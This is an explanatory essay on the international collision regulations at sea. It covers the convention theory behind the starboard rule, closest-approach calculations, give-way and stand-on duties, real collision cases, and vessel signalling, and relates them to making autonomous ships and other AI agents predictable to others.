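# Making autonomous agents' intentions predictable to others: the collision rules at sea and what they teach multi-agent AI

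## Why vessels need a shared rule, and the terms used to describe an encounter

The COLREGs (the Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972) are the traffic rules for vessels. They specify which of two approaching vessels keeps out of the way, which lights a vessel carries at night and which sound signals accompany a manoeuvre. Vessels need these shared rules even when their crews are skilled, because whether one ship's turn is safe depends on what the other ship does at the same time. Engineers now have to build the rules into ships that steer themselves. Designers of other AI agents face the same difficulty when their agents have to work around people or around agents built by another company.

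### Two ships meeting end on

Take two ships on opposite courses along the same line, five nautical miles apart, each making 15 knots. They close at 30 knots and will meet in ten minutes. Each master can turn to starboard (right) or to port (left). If both turn to starboard, the ships draw apart, because they face opposite ways, and they pass port side to port side. If both turn to port, they pass starboard to starboard, just as safely. If one turns to starboard and the other to port, both ships move to the same side of the original line and the danger remains. With a safe passing worth 1 to each ship and a collision worth 0, the choices look like this:

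| | Ship B turns to starboard | Ship B turns to port |
|---|---|---|
| **Ship A turns to starboard** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ship A turns to port** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Physics gives no reason to prefer one of the two safe cells over the other. Kemp points out in his 1973 doctoral thesis, *Factors in the Prevention of Collisions at Sea*, that the masters can't sort themselves into different roles by looking, either. Each has the other dead ahead, so any rule based on what they see must give both the same instruction. Thomas Gray, the British official who defended the starboard rule in an 1867 pamphlet, argued that the only alternative was to send both ships to port, which would be neither simpler nor more effective. He was right, but the same argument would support a port rule equally well.

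Suppose a master knows only the habits of other masters, a fraction p of whom turn to starboard. Turning to starboard then succeeds with probability p and turning to port with probability 1 − p, so starboard is the better choice once p exceeds one half, whatever the others' reasons. If every master acts independently on the same odds, a fraction 2p(1 − p) of meetings go wrong. That is half of them when habits are evenly split, 18 per cent when nine masters in ten turn to starboard, and about 2 per cent when ninety-nine in a hundred do. An even split is as bad as every master tossing a coin, even though either habit would work if all masters shared it.

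Ships need a formal rule because a large ship takes minutes to turn or stop, so its master may get only one try at avoiding a collision. Kemp questioned this need, since people cross a crowded station concourse without a formal rule, but two pedestrians who step to the same side can stop and try again within a second. He also calculated that ships in the Dover Strait would collide about 5,000 times a year if they moved at random, like molecules in a gas, compared with roughly four collisions a year in the early 1970s. He did not credit the rules with the whole difference, because pedestrians also collide far less often than they would if they moved at random.

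Problems of this shape are coordination problems, and Cannell (1981), in *Collision Avoidance as a Game of Co-ordination*, brought that idea to the rules at sea, citing the philosopher David Lewis among others. Lewis's book *Convention* (1969) is still arguably the received view of what a convention is, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his definition, which concerns a regularity R in the behaviour of a population that keeps meeting the same situation. Let the population be ships' masters, the situation an end-on meeting, and R the practice of turning to starboard. R is a convention if and only if these five things are true:

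1. Every master turns to starboard.
2. Every master expects the rest to do so.
3. The masters have roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of turns.
4. Each master wants everyone to turn to starboard, provided that all the others, or all but one, do.
5. Some rival practice exists, here turning to port, that they would want everyone to follow on the same proviso, and nobody can follow both at once.

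Lewis adds that all this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. He later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

The second and fourth conditions keep the practice going. A master who expects the other ship to turn to starboard has good reason to do the same, so the practice is an equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, in which no agent gains by changing only its own choice. The fifth condition makes the practice arbitrary. Together, these conditions explain why a shared expectation matters more than which rule is chosen. Replacing "both to starboard" with "both to port" would do no harm if every master switched on the same night, but it would cause fatal collisions if only half of them did.

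Critics have attacked nearly every part of the definition. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore, for example, reject the requirement of common knowledge. At sea, the first layers of that knowledge seem to matter most. A master has to expect the other ship to turn to starboard, and has to believe that the other master expects the same of him, or he will worry that the other ship will dodge at the last minute.

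The third condition fits an end-on meeting better than most other encounters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people whose phone call drops. Both want to resume it, but each would rather the other paid for the new call. If both ring at once, they get a busy signal. Ships on crossing courses resemble the callers, since the one that turns aside loses time and fuel. In a crossing, the COLREGs require one ship, the give-way vessel, to keep clear, and the other, the stand-on vessel, to hold its course and speed at first so that the give-way vessel can plan around it.

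### From the Trinity House rules to the 1972 convention

Before steam, the wind determined which ship gave way. By the end of the eighteenth century, British seamen had a written rule that a vessel with the wind on its port side gave way to one with the wind on its starboard side. Steamers could go in any direction whatever the wind, and local customs for them differed. Kemp (2007), in *The Colregs and the Princess Alice*, notes that ships kept to the port side in the Mersey and to the starboard side in the Thames. In 1831 a House of Commons committee proposed that two steamers unexpectedly meeting "stem on" should both turn to port, but nobody put the proposal into effect.

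On 30 October 1840 Trinity House, the corporation responsible for English lighthouses and pilots, issued the opposite rule. When two steamers had to cross so near as to risk collision, each was to put its "helm to port", which then meant turning the ship to starboard, and they were to pass port to port. Trinity House could not make law, but according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Henry Labouchere told the Commons in February 1841 that the Admiralty had adopted the rules, that the steam trade had generally done so too, and that his advisers thought legislation undesirable. This is how a Lewisian convention should spread, but masters also had a second motive, because courts took the rules as evidence of what a competent seaman would do.

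The UK Parliament legislated anyway, and the *Steam Navigation Act 1846* became law on 28 August of that year. It required steamers to pass port to port where that was safe and to keep to the starboard side of rivers and narrow channels, with a fine of up to £50 for neglect. Acts of 1851 and 1854 restored the explicit order to turn to starboard and extended it to sailing ships. The order had a serious flaw, which a Captain Drew explained to a parliamentary committee in 1860. One master may judge that two ships will pass clear and hold his course. The other, more cautious, may turn to starboard as the rule requires and cause a collision, which afterwards seems to prove that there was danger all along.

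New rules, agreed between Britain and France, took effect in 1863, and more than thirty maritime states had adopted them by the end of 1864. They confined the double turn to ships meeting end on or nearly end on. In most other encounters, they put the duty to act mainly on one ship. The drafters also dropped the rule about keeping to the starboard side of narrow channels, although it had worked well.

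Fifteen years later, on the evening of 3 September 1878, the excursion steamer *Princess Alice* met the collier *Bywell Castle* at a bend in the Thames. The collier's captain turned to starboard, in line with the lapsed channel rule. The steamer's captain turned to port, probably to stay on the inside of the bend, where the tide against him was weaker. Kemp calls this speculation, since the steamer's captain did not survive. About 600 people drowned. Each turn was reasonable on its own, but the combination was one of the bad outcomes in the table. In 1876 a joint official committee had recommended restoring the channel rule, but the change did not take effect until 1880.

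An international conference in London in 1972 produced the present convention, which has been in force since 1977. It still requires ships meeting end on to turn to starboard. In 2007, Kemp still thought this rule dangerous because it requires both ships to act, and their actions can conflict.

### Measuring the risk of collision

Drew's two masters disagreed about whether there was any danger, so ships need a shared test of risk as well as a shared rule for turning. The traditional test uses the compass bearing, the direction from one's own ship to the other. If the range is closing and the bearing does not appreciably change, the navigator must assume a risk of collision. This test appears in a late nineteenth-century version of the rules reprinted by Kemp, and it remains in the COLREGs. It works because a ship that gets closer on a constant bearing is, as seen from one's own deck, coming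 straight down the line of sight.

Radar and computers turn the same idea into two numbers. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the point at which two vessels will be nearest if both hold course and speed. DCPA is the distance between them at that point and TCPA the time until they reach it. Let r be the other ship's position relative to one's own, and v its velocity minus one's own. After a time t the separation is r + vt, and its squared length is |r|² + 2t(r·v) + t²|v|². Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives the moment when the ships are closest:

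TCPA = −(r·v)/|v|²

DCPA = |r + v·TCPA|

A negative TCPA means that the ships have already passed their closest point. If v is zero, the distance between the ships stays constant and TCPA is undefined.

Suppose own ship heads north at 12 knots, and another ship, 3 miles to the east and 4 miles to the north, heads west at 9 knots. Then r = (3, 4) and v = (−9, −12), so r·v = −75 and |v|² = 225. TCPA is a third of an hour, or 20 minutes, and DCPA is zero, so the ships will collide if neither acts. If the other ship were heading west at 12 knots instead, it would cross ahead of own ship, with a TCPA of 17.5 minutes and a DCPA of about 0.7 miles, which is still uncomfortably close. Porathe's 2019 discussion paper, *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS*, cites a Nautical Institute guideline of 2 miles in the open sea and 1 mile in restricted waters.

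Changes in bearing are also hard to see by eye at long range, when there is most room to act, so a safe passing can look almost identical to a collision. The bearing changes at a rate of DCPA × |v|/|r|², in radians per unit of time. For a ship due to pass a mile off at a relative speed of 25 knots, that is about a sixth of a degree per minute at 12 miles and more than two and a half degrees per minute at 3 miles.

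### Predictable and legible movement

DCPA and TCPA are forecasts based on the assumption that no ship turns or changes speed, and Porathe notes that this often fails because the other ship's intentions are unknown. Roboticists have mathematically defined two properties of movement that help an observer here, predictability and legibility. Predictability is how closely behaviour matches what an observer who already knows the agent's goal would expect. A ferry that runs straight between its two harbours is predictable to anyone who knows its timetable. Legibility is how quickly and surely an observer can infer the goal from the behaviour. When a ship nears an island with a channel on either side, another master can tell which channel it will take if it moves to the right early, but not if it stays in the middle until the last moment. The early move may make the track slightly longer, so a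 ship can become more legible but less predictable to someone who knows its destination and expects it to take the efficient path.

Radio provides some information that a ship's movement doesn't show. The Automatic Identification System (AIS) broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed, from which other ships can calculate DCPA and TCPA. VHF (very high frequency) radio lets officers on nearby ships speak to each other. ABS's *Brief* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, introduced a newer data-exchange system on VHF as an alternative to AIS.

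An autonomous ship, officially a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), can operate to some degree without human interaction, though it may still have people aboard. The relevant condition for collision avoidance is "autonomous mode", which Porathe defines as a computer program navigating, making decisions and carrying them out, whether or not an officer stands by. The IMO's first safety code for such ships took effect on 1 July 2026. It covers cargo ships and is not mandatory, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. A binding version should enter into force in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

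Autonomous ships will probably share the water with ships under human command for decades, and their better foresight could make them harder for human crews to understand. Porathe imagines a program that tracks every vessel over a long range, detects a close encounter several hours before a human navigator would, and alters course at once. The manoeuvre might be sound, but an officer on a nearby ship would not know the reason for it.

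## How the rules decide who gives way and when

In clear weather, two navigators can work out which ship gives way without communicating, because both follow the same steps under the COLREGs. Each determines whether there is a risk of collision, then what kind of encounter it is, and then whether either vessel is of a type that changes which one gives way. In most encounters, one ship must then keep clear while the other keeps its course and speed.

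Two cargo ships are under engine power. Ship A heads north at 15 knots. Ship B is 8 nautical miles east and 8 north of A, and heads west at 15 knots. Relative to A, B's position is r = (8, 8) and its velocity is v = (−15, −15). TCPA is therefore 240/450 of an hour, or 32 minutes, and DCPA is zero. If neither ship acts, they will collide.

### Establishing the risk

Rule 7 requires every vessel to use "all available means" to determine whether a risk of collision exists (NOAA, *Navigation Rules*, 2026). A steady compass bearing to an approaching vessel is enough to show that it does. For example, B stays exactly northeast of A for all 32 minutes while the range falls from 11.3 miles to zero. In a 2021 case about the container ship *Ever Smart* and the tanker *Alexandra 1*, the UK Supreme Court ruled that a steady bearing to an approaching vessel establishes the risk and that other evidence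 can't rebut it.

The judges also kept the compass bearing as the basic test, ahead of radar and AIS, because the rules apply even to a dinghy with an outboard motor and electronic aids can be broken or switched off. On the night of the collision, the tanker's AIS wasn't working. The container ship had an automatic radar plotting aid (ARPA), which calculates other vessels' courses and closest approaches, but it was tracking the pilot's launch instead of the tanker.

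Ships can collide even when the bearing between them is changing, if they are at close range or if one is very large or towing, because a bearing taken on one part of a long object is a poor guide to the rest of it. Rule 7 also forbids assumptions based on scanty information. In May 2003 the yacht *Wahkuna* was due to pass about 0.8 miles ahead of a container ship in poor visibility in the English Channel. The MAIB, the UK's marine accident investigator, found that the skipper had misread his radar and thought the container ship was passing 1.5 miles ahead of him. He therefore took his engine out of gear, which put the two vessels on a collision course. According to the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, an officer on the *Jag Arnav* judged by eye that another vessel would pass clear, checked neither radar nor AIS, and took no action before the two collided.

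The rule gives no distance at which risk of collision begins. *With Eyes Open into the Jaws of Death* (Bozzi, 2024) examines an English judgment on the collision of the *FMG Sydney* and the *MSC Apollo* off Tianjin in August 2020. *Apollo* was the give-way vessel. The mariners advising the judge put the smallest safe passing distance at half a mile if *Apollo* passed astern of *Sydney*, and a mile if it passed ahead. The judge held that risk began twelve minutes before the collision, when the projected passing distance fell below the safe minimum. *Apollo*'s side had argued that there was no risk as long as the ships could still avoid each other.

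### Classifying the encounter

Under Rule 13, a vessel is overtaking if it comes up on another from more than 22.5° behind a line running straight out from the other's side. The overtaking vessel must keep clear until it is past, even if a later change in bearing makes the encounter look like a crossing. Rule 14 covers power-driven vessels meeting on opposite or nearly opposite courses. Both turn to starboard, so neither is a stand-on vessel. Rule 15, the crossing rule, covers all other converging courses between power-driven vessels. The vessel that has the other on its own starboard side keeps out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoids crossing ahead.

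In a crossing, unlike an end-on meeting, the two masters see different things. B is 45° off A's starboard bow, which puts A 45° off B's port bow. Each master can tell his own role from what he sees, and both conclude that A gives way. The opposite rule, under which B gives way, would also have worked, so this too is a convention in Lewis's sense.

The lower courts in the *Ever Smart* case held that the crossing rule didn't apply, partly because the tanker *Alexandra 1* wasn't on a steady course. It was waiting for its pilot, moving at one or two knots while its heading wandered. The Supreme Court held that the rule doesn't require a steady course, since two ships can close on a steady bearing even when one of them is steering erratically. Jackson (2022), in *The Application of the Collision Regulations*, agrees with the result and praises the court for leaving no gaps in who has to keep clear.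 After the ruling, the Admiralty Court raised the tanker's share of the liability from 20 to 30 per cent.

Rule 18 can reverse the answer, because it favours vessels that have more trouble manoeuvring. A power-driven vessel keeps clear of four kinds:

- a vessel "not under command", which some exceptional circumstance has left unable to manoeuvre as the rules require;
- a vessel whose work restricts its movement, such as a cable layer;
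- a vessel fishing with gear that limits its manoeuvres;
- a vessel under sail.

A sailing vessel keeps clear of vessels that are not under command, restricted in their ability to manoeuvre, or fishing. A fishing vessel keeps clear of the first two as far as possible. A power-driven vessel must give way to a trawler with its nets out, even when the trawler has it to starboard. The overtaking rule takes priority over this ranking, so a yacht under sail that overtakes a tanker must keep clear of it. Ships that can hardly leave their course because of their draught get weaker protection. Most other vessels should avoid impeding them, but these ships must still follow the rest of the rules. When two sailing vessels meet, Rule 12 uses the wind to determine which one gives way.

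### The duty to give way

Under Rule 16, the give-way vessel must act early and change its course or speed by enough to stay well clear. The UK Supreme Court called this duty almost unqualified. The only express exceptions are that a ship need not do the impossible and may depart from the rule to avoid immediate danger. Rule 8 adds that a change of course or speed should be large enough for the other vessel's crew to notice easily, and that the crew making the change must check its effect until the other vessel is past and clear. The give-way vessel may slow down or stop.

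Suppose A acts after 12 minutes, when the ships are 7.1 miles apart and 20 minutes from collision. B's relative position is now (5, 5). If A turns 60° to starboard, its velocity becomes (13.0, 7.5), and B's velocity relative to A becomes (−28.0, −7.5). DCPA rises to about 3.5 miles, and A passes astern of B. A 10° turn would raise DCPA to only 0.6 miles.

Turning late reduces the passing distance, just as turning too little does. For a given turn, the passing distance is proportional to the range at which the ship makes it. The same 60° turn gives 1.8 miles if A makes it ten minutes before the ships would collide, and 0.9 miles at five minutes. These figures don't allow for the time A needs to swing round.

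Mariners usually act much earlier than their ships' handling limits require. Salter's *Codifying Good Seamanship into Machine Executable Rules* (2018) describes how he explained the COLREGs to the engineers of MAXCMAS, a British project on autonomous vessels. He thinks most mariners on ships of about 200 metres would alter course at least 12 minutes before the closest approach. International standards require a ship to be able to turn 90° within four or five of its own lengths, and a 215-metre bulk carrier at 16 knots covers five lengths in a little over two minutes. Acting earlier lets the crew use less rudder.

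*Apollo* shows how a series of small alterations can go wrong. It turned 10° to port about ten minutes before the collision and then made three more turns of 5°. The last turn changed its projected path from passing 0.4 miles astern of *Sydney* to passing 0.2 miles ahead. The court held that *Apollo* should have turned to starboard at least seven minutes before the collision. Doubt about the other ship can also lead a master to do too little. The Danish Maritime Accident Investigation Board's *Marine Accident Report on Collision Between Ice Rose and Kazanets* (2021) found that the master of *Ice Rose* hesitated to make a large turn because he was unsure of the other ship's course and intentions. Neither ship made a large turn, and they collided.

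### The three stages of the stand-on duty

B's duty changes as the ships get closer. Rule 17 sets out three stages:

| Stage | When it begins | What B does |
|---|---|---|
| Must hold | There is a risk of collision and A has to keep clear | Keeps its course and speed |
| May act | It becomes apparent that A is not taking appropriate action | May manoeuvre to avoid the collision by itself |
| Must act | The ships are so close that A alone can no longer avoid a collision | Takes whatever action will best help to avoid it |

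Holding course may look like doing nothing, but A's plan depends on it. A's master chose a 60° turn on the assumption that B would keep heading west at 15 knots. Here is the DCPA, in miles, for different combinations of turns after 12 minutes:

| | B holds | B turns 60° to port | B turns 60° to starboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| **A turns 60° to starboard** | 3.5 | 0 | 6.1 |

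Any one of these turns is enough if the other ship holds its course. But if A turns to starboard and B to port, the two turns cancel out exactly, and the ships collide in just under 15 minutes, over five minutes sooner than if neither had turned. B's master can't see which manoeuvre A's master intends, but holding course ensures that he doesn't undo it. In 1908 an English judge explained that the stand-on vessel keeps its course and speed so that the give-way vessel can keep clear. American judges cited by Bozzi warned that navigation would become "a game of bluff" if the stand-on vessel had to guess whether the other would obey the rules.

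Two turns to starboard would leave more than 6 miles between the ships, but a rule requiring both to turn makes two ships leave their course when one would do. British law had such a rule in the 1850s, and Captain Drew objected that one master might keep his course because he saw no need to turn.

A stand-on vessel still legally keeps its course and speed if it slows down to pick up a pilot or follows a bend in a river. The UK Supreme Court added that the purpose of the change must be reasonably apparent to the give-way vessel, which otherwise couldn't plan around it.

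The second stage was new in 1972. Under the previous rules, the stand-on vessel had to keep its course and speed until the give-way vessel could no longer prevent a collision alone. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Proceedings of the Marine Safety Council* (1973) told American mariners that they would be able to act "somewhat earlier". If B acts in a crossing, it should, circumstances permitting, avoid turning to port for a vessel on its own port side, a turn that would cancel A's. A remains responsible for keeping clear throughout.

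The rule gives no time or distance for moving from either stage to the next, and a master can act too early or too late. If he turns while the other ship is already giving way, he has no legal excuse for leaving his course. If he waits too long, he may share the blame, because courts have come to treat "may act" as close to a duty. In a 1985 case, an English judge put 30 per cent of the blame on the stand-on vessel, whose crew should have noticed much earlier that the other ship would cross ahead. Courts do make generous allowance for a master when another ship's failure has put him in this position.

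The start of the third stage depends on what the *other* ship can still do, which the stand-on master has to estimate. *What are the duties of a stand-on vessel?* (2019), by the marine insurer Gard, cites a Nautical Institute guide that recommends acting when the time left equals the time needed to travel six ship lengths. For a 250-metre ship at 16 knots this is three minutes, which Gard thinks may be too close for comfort. If B is 250 metres long, its third stage begins with the ships about 1.1 miles apart. If its master begins to doubt A at the 12-minute mark, by which point Salter would expect most mariners to have acted, the rule leaves the decision to him for almost nine minutes.

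### Fog and immediate danger

The crossing rule and the stand-on duty apply only when vessels can see each other. In or near fog, heavy rain or anything else that restricts visibility, vessels out of sight of each other come under Rule 19, and no vessel has the right or the duty to stand on. A vessel that detects another by radar alone must work out whether a close-quarters situation is developing and, if so, take avoiding action in ample time. A likely reason for having no stand-on vessel is that roles depend on the other vessel's type and heading, which radar shows poorly or not at all. A crew also can't be sure that the other vessel has detected theirs.

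When both ships are free to act, their turns could again cancel each other out. Rule 19 reduces this danger by restricting which way they turn. As far as possible, a vessel should not turn to port to avoid another that is forward of its beam, unless it is overtaking that vessel, and should not turn towards a vessel beside or behind it. In the example, A would be forward of B's beam, so B would have to avoid turning to port. If both ships alter course, they should therefore both turn to starboard, which gives the 6.1 miles in the table. A crew that hears a fog signal apparently from ahead must slow to the minimum speed at which the ship can still be steered, unless they have established that there is no risk of collision.

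Rule 2 covers cases in which obeying another rule would cause an accident. Navigators must consider special circumstances that may make it necessary to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. As a judge said in a nineteenth-century case, no captain has to sail "with his eyes open into the jaws of death". Navigators are also answerable for neglecting any precaution that good seamanship requires. Together, these two duties can require a master to depart from a rule, and if he follows it into a collision, he can't defend himself by saying he obeyed it.

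The exception is narrow. The UK Supreme Court described it as a "stern test of necessity", and a master who relies on it must prove that obeying the rule would have caused the danger. He can't depart from a rule because another manoeuvre seemed more convenient or somewhat safer. A looser exception would give the other ship's crew less reason to expect obedience.

### The *Fu Shan Hai* and the *Gdynia*

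A rule that makes a ship hold its course towards another seems dangerous if the other ship does nothing. The collision of the *Fu Shan Hai* and the *Gdynia* on 31 May 2003 tests this objection well, because the crew of the *Fu Shan Hai*, the stand-on vessel, watched the other ship for more than half an hour in clear weather. The *Fu Shan Hai* was a 225-metre bulk carrier carrying about 66,000 tonnes of fertiliser. The *Gdynia*, a 100-metre container ship, had the *Fu Shan Hai* to starboard and therefore had to give way.

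According to the Danish Maritime Authority's *Collision between Chinese bulk carrier Fu Shan Hai and Cypriot container vessel* (2003), the bulk carrier's master saw *Gdynia* at 11:45, seven miles off. His radar showed that it would pass 0.7 miles ahead, and by noon that distance had fallen to 0.4 miles. He kept his course and speed. *Gdynia*'s master handed over the watch at noon without having plotted the bulk carrier to starboard. His second officer plotted it at 12:03 and decided at 12:08 to turn 25° to starboard and pass astern.

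*Gdynia*'s electronic chart data show that the turn began only at about 12:11 and took about four minutes to reach 25°. By then the ships were 1.1 miles apart. The officer put the wheel hard to starboard, but at 12:18 *Gdynia* struck *Fu Shan Hai*'s port side. Nobody was hurt, but *Fu Shan Hai* sank that evening. Danish and Swedish teams recovered 1,200 tonnes of oil, and the clean-up cost about 8.8 million euros, according to Cedre's *Fu Shan Hai/Gdynia*.

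Even a prompt turn of 25° would have been a mistake. Based on the positions and speeds on the chart system at 12:08, *Gdynia* was due to pass a little under half a mile ahead of *Fu Shan Hai*. An instant 25° turn would have reduced this to about a tenth of a mile, less than the length of the bulk carrier. The officer was turning in the right direction, but a ship that is due to pass ahead must turn through the collision course to pass astern. The investigators calculated that a turn to due north at 12:08 would have taken *Gdynia* about a mile astern and would have made its intention clear.

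*Fu Shan Hai*'s master sounded a warning on the whistle at 12:10 and stopped his engine at 12:13. He told the investigators that he couldn't turn because of shallow water to starboard and two small boats to port. They disagreed, since the shoal was still about three miles away. A 60° turn to starboard, begun when the ships were about a mile and a half apart, would have put his ship on almost the same heading as *Gdynia*. Stopping the engine achieved little, because even without cargo the ship needed more than ten minutes to come to rest that way. Slowing down also hindered *Gdynia*'s attempt to pass astern, which required the larger ship to move out of the way. The investigators thought the master should have also reversed the engine, signalled that he was doing so, and called *Gdynia* by radio.

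They named *Gdynia*'s late and insufficient turn as the primary cause. The stand-on duty partly explains the long wait, since it gave the bulk carrier's master a reason to stand on while the projected passing distance shrank. But it didn't oblige him to wait until the end, because the second stage of Rule 17 already allowed him to turn. When he did act, he chose a measure that could hardly work in the five minutes left.

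The *Sydney* case shows the opposite danger. *Sydney*'s master changed course in the last few minutes to give *Apollo* room, because he expected it to turn to starboard. The ships collided, although there was evidence that they would have narrowly missed each other if he had held his course. The court still found his decision justified because *Apollo*'s failure to keep clear had forced it on him.

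Some crews still fail to act at all. When *Apache* and *Serinah* collided near Belfast, neither vessel had taken avoiding action in line with the COLREGs, and *Serinah* sank (MAIB, 2026). Abolishing the stand-on duty would do little for a crew that takes no action, and it would expose everyone else to turns that cancel each other out. The objection is stronger against the second stage, because its start is vague. Salter's project had to specify when to act. If the other ship doesn't comply, MAXCMAS waits for half of a preset time limit, then makes a large turn or stops. A fixed limit might have prompted *Fu Shan Hai*'s master to turn while he still had room, though the right limit would vary with the size and speed of the ships. It would not have made *Gdynia*'s slow turn any easier to see, and the officers on *Fu Shan Hai* noticed that turn only about two minutes before the collision.

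## How vessels signal what they are and what they will do

A give-way vessel's manoeuvre reassures the other crew only once they can recognise it. The officers on *Fu Shan Hai*, for example, took minutes to notice *Gdynia*'s slow turn. Crews learn about another ship from its movement, lights, whistle, AIS and voice radio, and in recent trials they have also seen its planned route on a chart screen. Most of these channels show what a ship is or is doing now. Voice radio and shared routes can also show what it will do next, but a wrong or misunderstood message can be worse than no message.

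### Course changes and lights

Rule 8(b), as NOAA prints it, requires a manoeuvre to be "readily apparent" to another vessel by eye or by radar, and discourages a succession of small changes. Small changes are especially hard to detect on radar, because a plotting aid calculates another ship's course from its successive positions and needs time to register a turn. If a second small turn follows the first, the estimated course is out of date again.

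Porathe retells a collision in the English Channel in the early 1970s in which both ships turned gradually. The captain of the ferry *St. Germain*, bound from Dunkirk to Dover, turned slowly to port, intending to run southwest outside the traffic lanes until he found a clearer place to cross them at a right angle. The pilot of a bulk carrier coming up the lanes correctly recognised the radar echo as the Dover ferry, and knowing its destination made him too sure that it would cross ahead of him. That would have made his ship the give-way vessel, so he altered course to starboard in small steps. The ferry kept turning to port, the ships collided, and *St. Germain* sank, killing a number of passengers.

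At night, lights make a turn easier to see. A power-driven vessel shows a white masthead light forward, and a ship of 50 metres or more shows a second, higher one further aft. It also has a green sidelight to starboard and a red one to port, each visible from dead ahead to 22.5° behind the line straight out from that side. A white sternlight covers the remaining 135°. The boundaries between these arcs match the kinds of encounter, so when two power-driven vessels approach each other with a risk of collision, a navigator can read his duty from the colours:

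| What he sees of the other ship | Where he is | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Both sidelights, with the masthead lights in line | Ahead of it | Turns to starboard, as the other ship also must |
| Red sidelight, on his own starboard side | Off its port bow or side | Keeps out of the way |
| Green sidelight, on his own port side | Off its starboard bow or side | Keeps course and speed |
| Sternlight only | Behind it | Keeps out of the way, as the overtaking vessel |

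In the crossing of ships A and B, B's crew first see A's green light. When A turns 60° to starboard, its bow swings past B, so the green light disappears and the red one appears. A's two masthead lights line up and then separate in the opposite order. After a 10° turn, B's crew would still see green, with the masthead lights slightly closer together. A has to turn more than 45° here to change the colour they see. If A slowed down instead, its lights would look the same, and B's crew would have to infer the change from A's bearing.

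Large ships' sidelights need to be visible from only 3 miles away, and their masthead lights from 6. A and B close at about 21 knots, so they are 3 miles apart about eight and a half minutes before they would collide. Salter estimates that most mariners would turn at least 12 minutes before the collision, when the ships are still more than 4 miles apart and the other crew may see only the masthead lights.

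Other lights, and black shapes by day, show approaching crews what a vessel can't do. A vessel not under command shows two red lights, one above the other, or two balls. One whose work restricts its movement shows red, white and red lights, or a ball, a diamond and a ball. A ship towing astern adds a second masthead light above the first, a third if the tow is longer than 200 metres, and a yellow light above its sternlight. A yacht that uses its engine while its sails are up counts as power-driven, so by day its crew must hoist a cone, point downwards. Without the cone, other crews would see sails and give the yacht a priority it no longer has. A crew that forgets to switch off the two red lights after an engine repair misleads nearby crews about who has to give way.

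Signalling by lights works least well for small craft. A boat under 12 metres needs sidelights visible for only one mile, which a ship at 15 knots covers in four minutes. A motorboat under 7 metres that can't exceed 7 knots may show a single all-round white light, adding sidelights only if practicable, and a rowing boat's crew may just keep a torch ready. An all-round white light shows that a boat is there but not which way it is heading, and from a distance it looks like the sternlight of a larger vessel.

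### Whistle signals

Crews use the whistle to tell nearby vessels which way their ship is turning before the turn is visible. Under the international rule reproduced in Cult of Sea's *Rule 34*, one short blast means "I am altering my course to starboard", two mean a turn to port, and three mean that the engines are running astern. Power-driven vessels must give these signals when they manoeuvre under the rules in sight of another vessel, and any vessel may repeat them with a light. These signals need no reply because they describe an action the crew are already taking.

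On United States inland waters, the same blasts mean something different. According to the United States Code's *Maneuvering and warning signals (Rule 34)* (2003), one short blast means "I intend to leave you on my port side". This plan is safe only if the other ship's master accepts it.

The international rules provide for this kind of proposal in one situation, when a ship in a narrow channel may be able to overtake only if the ship ahead makes room. The overtaking crew sound two long blasts, then one or two short ones to show the side on which they intend to pass. If the crew ahead agree, they answer with a set signal and make room. If they are in doubt, they can sound the doubt signal. Even after an agreement, the overtaking ship must still keep clear.

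The doubt signal is at least five short, rapid blasts. A crew must sound it when they don't understand another vessel's intentions or actions, or doubt that the vessel is doing enough to avoid a collision. The signal alerts the other crew to a problem without identifying it, so they have to work out what they have missed.

Sound also doesn't travel far. An annex to the COLREGs puts the typical whistle range of a ship of 200 metres or more at about two miles. When *Fu Shan Hai*'s master sounded his warning at 12:10, the ships were roughly two miles apart, so *Gdynia*'s officer may not have heard it. A give-way vessel that turns at seven miles, as A does, is far out of earshot. An autonomous ship would also need to recognise the signals automatically. Marine Link's *Autonomous Cargo Ships and New Collision Regulations* (2022) leaves open whether sound and speech recognition would satisfy the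 rules, and notes that American courts have held ships liable for misusing sound signals or failing to answer radio calls.

### AIS and voice radio

AIS works over a much longer range and identifies the ship, but it normally transmits the ship's current state, not its plans. In *MGN 324 (M+F) Amendment 2* (2022), the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency tells officers to base decisions primarily on sight and radar, partly because the COLREGs don't provide for AIS. Leisure craft, fishing vessels and warships may not carry it, a master may switch it off, and a crew may enter faulty data. The U.S. Coast Guard has also warned that transmitting on a VHF radio can block a ship's AIS reception, and the display won't show that this has happened. An officer who calls another ship to sort out an encounter may therefore be looking at that ship's old position.

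AIS can even suggest the wrong kind of encounter, because it gives course and speed over the ground, while the rules depend on movement through the water. Suppose two ships head due north and due south towards each other at 10 knots, in a current that flows east at 3 knots. Each master sees the other ship dead ahead with both sidelights showing, so they are meeting head-on. But their courses over the ground are 017° and 163°, about 33° from opposite, so a navigator who looked only at AIS might take the encounter for a crossing and expect one ship to stand on.

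The UK notice calls it "fraught with danger" for officers on approaching ships to discuss their manoeuvres by VHF radio. An officer can't be sure which ship has answered, even fluent speakers misunderstand each other, and the call takes time he could use to watch the radar and act. In 1995 the judge in a collision case thought it very probable that a radio conversation had contributed to the accident, if only by distracting the officers from their radar, and recommended that companies prohibit the practice.

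The notice gives three more examples:

- In a case published in 2002, an officer in fog asked for a "red to red" passing, meaning port side to port side. The other ship acknowledged. Because of his poor English, the caller had actually meant green to green. Neither crew monitored the result effectively, and the ships collided.
- In a case published in 2006, one of two approaching ships agreed to pass starboard to starboard with someone on an unidentified third vessel. The ships then turned towards each other.
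- In 2014 a bulk carrier and a container ship collided in open sea with hardly any traffic around them. Their officers had relied on VHF to negotiate a manoeuvre contrary to the COLREGs, in a language that a relieving officer didn't understand.

A misheard radio exchange also played a part in the *Ever Smart* collision.

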